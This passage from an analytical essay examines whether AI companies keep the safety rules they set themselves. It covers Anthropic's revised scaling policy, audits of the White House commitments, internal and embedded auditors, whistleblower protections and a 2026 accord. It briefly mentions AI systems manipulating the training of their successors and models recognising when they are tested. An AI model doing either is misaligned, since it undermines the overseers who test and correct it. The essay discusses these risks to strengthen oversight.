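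Then the daughter returns with a letter in which her mother wrote, "I wish I could go on talking to you after I'm gone." It dates from years before such products existed and reads more like an expression of love than permission. The founder, who likes the daughter and has already refused her once, says yes. The next customer brings a birthday card with a vaguer sentence. Another has no letter but is sure that his father would have enjoyed it. Each case is only a little weaker than the last, and after five or six the founder is no longer applying the consent rule, though nobody decided to drop it.

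The shuttle engineers made this mistake when they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. A firm can guard against it by comparing each new case with the original rule and its reasons, not just with the latest exception. Someone who doesn't profit from the sales, such as a member of the outside ethics committee, could check the whole register for drift once a year. Labelling a lenient decision a one-off is less reliable. When the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, it limited its reasoning to the present circumstances, but lawyers still cited the case in later election disputes.

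Firms must still be able to reverse their earlier decisions. Britain's House of Lords treated its own past decisions as binding until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them where that seemed right. The announcement was public, so people knew the practice had changed.

Companies are not always so open. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached its next safety level, it would define the level above that. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under that next level without having fully defined the one above. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company did not note in its main version history that it had dropped the promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed the change. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked and that its current policy did define capability thresholds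 for the higher level. There may have been good reasons for the change, but readers had to know about the original promise to look for them.

If the trial goes well and the chatbot company decides to accept looser evidence of consent, it should record why and tell the people it turned away under the old rule about the change.

The laboratory can rely on its past approvals less than the chatbot company can, because its next model will be more capable than the one it approved. Its past refusals are a better guide. If the laboratory refused unread code from one model because it was too dangerous, it should also refuse unread code from a stronger model, unless the laboratory has since become better at finding hidden flaws.

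## Whether firms keep the rules they write for themselves

The founder of the chatbot company can drift away from her consent rule because she wrote it, applies it and may change it. The laboratory is in the same position with its rule that a person reads every line of the new model's code. A legislature sets the speed limit, the police enforce it, and a driver in a hurry cannot raise it. Where no outside rule exists, the same firm writes the rule, enforces it and has to follow it, so it can excuse itself whenever the rule becomes burdensome.

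A firm's own rule can fail in three ways. For example, an AI laboratory might require a person to read every line of code before it goes into a training run. The laboratory could break the rule by using unread code on a busy night. It could weaken the rule shortly before the next model arrives, so that a person reads only the lines an older model flags. Or it could follow the rule only in form, with an engineer scrolling through 40,000 lines in an eight-hour day, more than one line a second, and marking them as read.

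A firm can break its own rules, weaken them, or follow them in form only, and each failure leaves different evidence. A broken rule leaves a gap in the logs. Anyone can spot a weakened rule by comparing two versions of the policy, but it is hard to judge whether the change was justified, because a firm that learns something should sometimes change its rules. A rule followed in form only may leave perfect records, so an inspector has to watch the work or repeat part of it.

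Companies rarely publish their own breaches, but Anthropic did so in October 2024, and its policy page still lists where it fell short in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, but the change also relaxed a rule the company had broken.

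### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Their promises included letting outsiders try to make their models misbehave, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what their models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much evidence the companies had published that they were keeping these commitments.

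They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, such as "Internal red-teaming" or "Insider threat detection program". They then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. This gave 480 scores.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The other five companies earned about eight of the 48 points available across the three indicators.

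A company could score zero without having broken a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Meta scored zero on weight security, but at the time it gave away the weights of its main models. Other signatories hardly built models. The scores can also be too high, because a company can earn the point with one convincing document whether or not its staff follow it. Wang and colleagues therefore could not detect rules that companies followed only on paper. They also could not tell whether companies would have done the same things without promising them.

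The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, whereas members of Responsible Care cut pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The difference may come from the data. The chemical study used emissions that plants had to report to the government, while Wang and colleagues used what companies chose to publish. Large AI companies with communications departments may simply publish more.

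Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence counts as success, and that companies publish a report after six months. Their study does not help with the laboratory's decision, because none of the 30 indicators covers using a model to build its successor.

### Grades for the policies themselves

Other researchers rate what companies promise. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frontier safety policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 policies would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

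The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that wants much stricter control of AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Its panel of outside experts graded eight companies on their conduct as well as their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

These ratings depend on the raters' view of what a good policy contains, and SaferAI's criteria favour the methods of older industries, which may not all suit AI. They are still needed alongside studies of compliance. A laboratory that keeps six of its ten promises has a compliance rate of 60 per cent. If it then deletes the four it broke, the rate rises to 100 per cent although nothing has become safer, and only a rating of the policy would show that it had been weakened.

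### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exceptions to this pledge changed across versions. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could also do so if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

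The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay work in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must then match them. An April amendment adds that Anthropic remains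 free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but does not commit it to doing so.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that announced the change:

- Its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with real people take so long that a stronger model is out before they finish.
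- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards it would need later may be impossible for one company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if a careful company pauses and others do not, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, report another justification. Under the old rules, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

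Critics mostly object that Anthropic had let people believe its old policy was binding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with better safeguards and with inspiring state laws. But he thinks it is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

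There is some evidence for that charge. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its stricter security standard into effect, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case about misaligned models. Two weeks later its new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. A rewrite of that size takes months, so the dates don't prove a motive, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Still, outsiders could not easily distinguish this from a firm moving a threshold because its models had reached it.

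Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use its exit clause, or drop it and explain why, and they preferred the last option because it was honest. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

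I think the argument about competition is weakest for decisions like the laboratory's, because a rival's carelessness does not fix a hidden flaw in one's own models. Anthropic's new policy describes the danger the laboratory faces, which is that an AI system inside a company manipulates how its successors are trained. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that this will not happen, but it promises only to report on the state of the risk itself. It expects to meet the higher standard but does not guarantee that it will.

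The new version improves on the old one by requiring the Risk Reports to cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of deciding that it falls under the rule. Anthropic can still change the policy, but only with the board's approval and a public record of the differences. It could also specify that a weaker rule takes effect only after 90 days and never applies to a model it has already trained.

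### Internal audit

Most large listed companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) starts from the usual division of work in banks. The people who run the business manage its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors, who take no part in either job, tell the board whether the arrangement works. A safety team is a poor judge of a test it helped design, but an internal auditor would not have that problem. Employees could also bring their concerns to the auditors.

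Access to the board matters most when executives are the problem. In 2002 internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, found billions of dollars of running costs recorded as long-term investments. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon admitted a fraud of $3.8 billion.

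Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of how the company makes decisions. A model audit gives the most direct evidence of danger but goes out of date fastest, because people find new ways around the model's safeguards. An audit of decision-making stays useful longer and needs fewer scarce specialists. It can show, for example, whether the person who approved a plan also proposed it, or whether anyone reversed a refusal without giving reasons. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone yet checks AI companies at this level.

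Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can spot bad practices. An accountant could confirm that a person signed off every file of training code, but would need an engineer's help to notice that nobody could have read it all in the time available.

### Auditors from outside

An outside auditor has less to fear from the chief executive than an employee does, but can still lose the contract. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

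California's AB 1405 addresses the more basic problem that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. It provides for a public register of auditors, run by a state agency, and a way to report an auditor's misconduct. In its 2025 text, the duty to enrol applied to audits that a state law requires. SB 53 requires no audits, so the register may at first do little about frontier models. Customers can use the register to see who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but enrolment doesn't prove that the auditor can find a flaw in a model.

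### Evaluators with a desk inside

Outside testers used to see a model mostly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research wants to do the embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it. The attack began during a test of mostly unreleased models, so examining a finished product would not have prevented it.

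In October 2026 six researchers from METR, which had earlier investigated that attack, began working inside Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic gave up its right to block what they publish and can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

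SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews than METR and needs permission to publish them. A middle group of evaluators can publish without permission but has less access than METR, so "independent evaluation" can mean very different things in a company's announcement. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors give them narrower access than employees have.

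Financial ties complicate the arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But one of its first evaluators was the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. Andersen's history with Enron suggests they were right. Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) reports that sceptics also distrust METR, a non-profit, citing its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

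Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large American banks. Those inspectors work for the government, which can order a bank to change, and even they miss things. Dozens worked at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, when its London traders were running up losses that eventually exceeded $6 billion. A later Senate inquiry found that the bank had stopped sending the inspectors some of the relevant reports and that they had been slow to notice. METR's team should therefore ask for a list of everything it isn't receiving.

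### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the first to know that a firm is not following its own rules, but they also have the most to lose by reporting it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic's policy rules out contract terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and the board hears about such reports every quarter. If a report concerns the officer responsible for the policy, it also goes to a board member.

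Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the statute, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. But the protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who sees code that no one has read going into a training run may not have that job, and the gradual harm she fears may not fit the statute's definition of catastrophe.

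The table compares how well each check might detect the three kinds of failure.

| Check | A broken rule | A weakened rule | A rule kept in form only | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Good, with access to logs | Can warn the board before the change | Good, if auditors repeat some of the work | Executives may influence its budget and careers |
| Outside auditor who visits once a year | Finds what the records show | Can compare versions | Poor | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
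| Embedded evaluators | Good while they are there | Can object in public | Better than other outsiders | The company decides whether they stay |
| Employees | Good for their own part of the work | Often know the real reason | Often know first | They risk their jobs |

None of this exists for the chatbot company, where a complaint from one of six people would not stay anonymous for long. The founder could put her consent rule into her customer contracts, which would let customers enforce it. Her supplier is a stronger check because it can cut off her company faster than any court could. In 2021 OpenAI ended Project December's access to its GPT-3 model after the site's creator, Jason Rohrer, refused to add safeguards it demanded. However, a supplier may know nothing about the rule she is breaking.

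### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is 308 words long. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Each company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems.
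2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to the arrangement Schuett recommended, with an outsider added. Because the first layer covers training, the accord applies earlier in development than the tests planned for the Standards Authority. The accord's wording does not clearly cover the laboratory's plan to have staff use a finished model internally to write another model's code.

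The accord gives outsiders little way to check whether companies comply. It sets no qualifications or independence test for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the audit results. It provides for no penalties or supervising agency, and it does not say what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is also no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards. The White House did not directly answer reporters who asked how the administration would monitor the promises, KSL reports.

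Wang and colleagues had asked for precise commitments that the public could verify. The accord is less precise and harder for the public to verify than the 2023 commitments, which at least required companies to report publicly on their models. It is stronger in giving outsiders a formal role in checking the controls.

### Flexible promises or binding law

The Cato Institute defends the voluntary approach, arguing that models change faster than statutes, so a law that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date or block better ones. Auditors can find a bad process before it hurts anyone, and companies can choose among them without waiting for the state to license any. If something goes wrong, the audit records help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their promises.

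The institute also worries that the accord does not bind new laboratories that never signed it, and that smaller firms had no say in rules that courts may later apply to them. Nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, and the institute fears arbitrary punishment as much as lax enforcement.

Supporters of binding law also cite the speed of AI development, but as a reason for it. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, told reporters that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" because new models arrive within weeks of each other and the serious problems are near. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps run the research group AI Now, said that self-regulation had consistently failed. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that both internal teams and hired evaluators are open to pressure. He also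 asked whether companies are the right people to make decisions with such broad consequences, which would remain a question even if they kept all their promises.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law can specify who checks a company without specifying which safeguards it uses. California's law already does a little of this. A large developer that materially changes its frontier AI framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each breach of the statute. But the company decides which promises go into that framework. Anthropic, like OpenAI, meets its statutory duties in a document separate from its own safety policy, so the state has less power over that policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February.

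Others distrust the laboratories' calls for regulation. According to Olson, David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown brokered by the leading laboratories would preserve their lead. Sacks calls the push for oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use the regulator to their own advantage. The investor Gavin Baker thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic's business.

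The argument has a sound economic basis. Much of the expense of complying with a rule is fixed. A yearly audit costing $2 million would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The largest companies also have the staff to help write the rules. A limit on training would hurt a laboratory that is catching up more than one that is ahead.

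The charge that regulation favors large firms over small ones fits some rules better than others. California's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they spare small firms. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, but his company can easily afford an audit, so his objection cannot be about the expense. Requiring companies to wait before using a model to help build its successor would also slow the leaders, perhaps the most, since they gain the most from automated research. A rule can also be right even if a company profits from it.

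People who make this charge usually prefer voluntary rules, but it also applies to the voluntary accord. Six large companies have agreed to meet and write standards. No small competitor takes part, and no public agency can overrule them. A law at least goes through a legislature, where their rivals can object.

One way to answer both complaints is to stop laboratories from choosing their own evaluators. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and a levy pays for most of its work. But some of its staff passed confidential lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which used them to improve its files before the inspections, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty.
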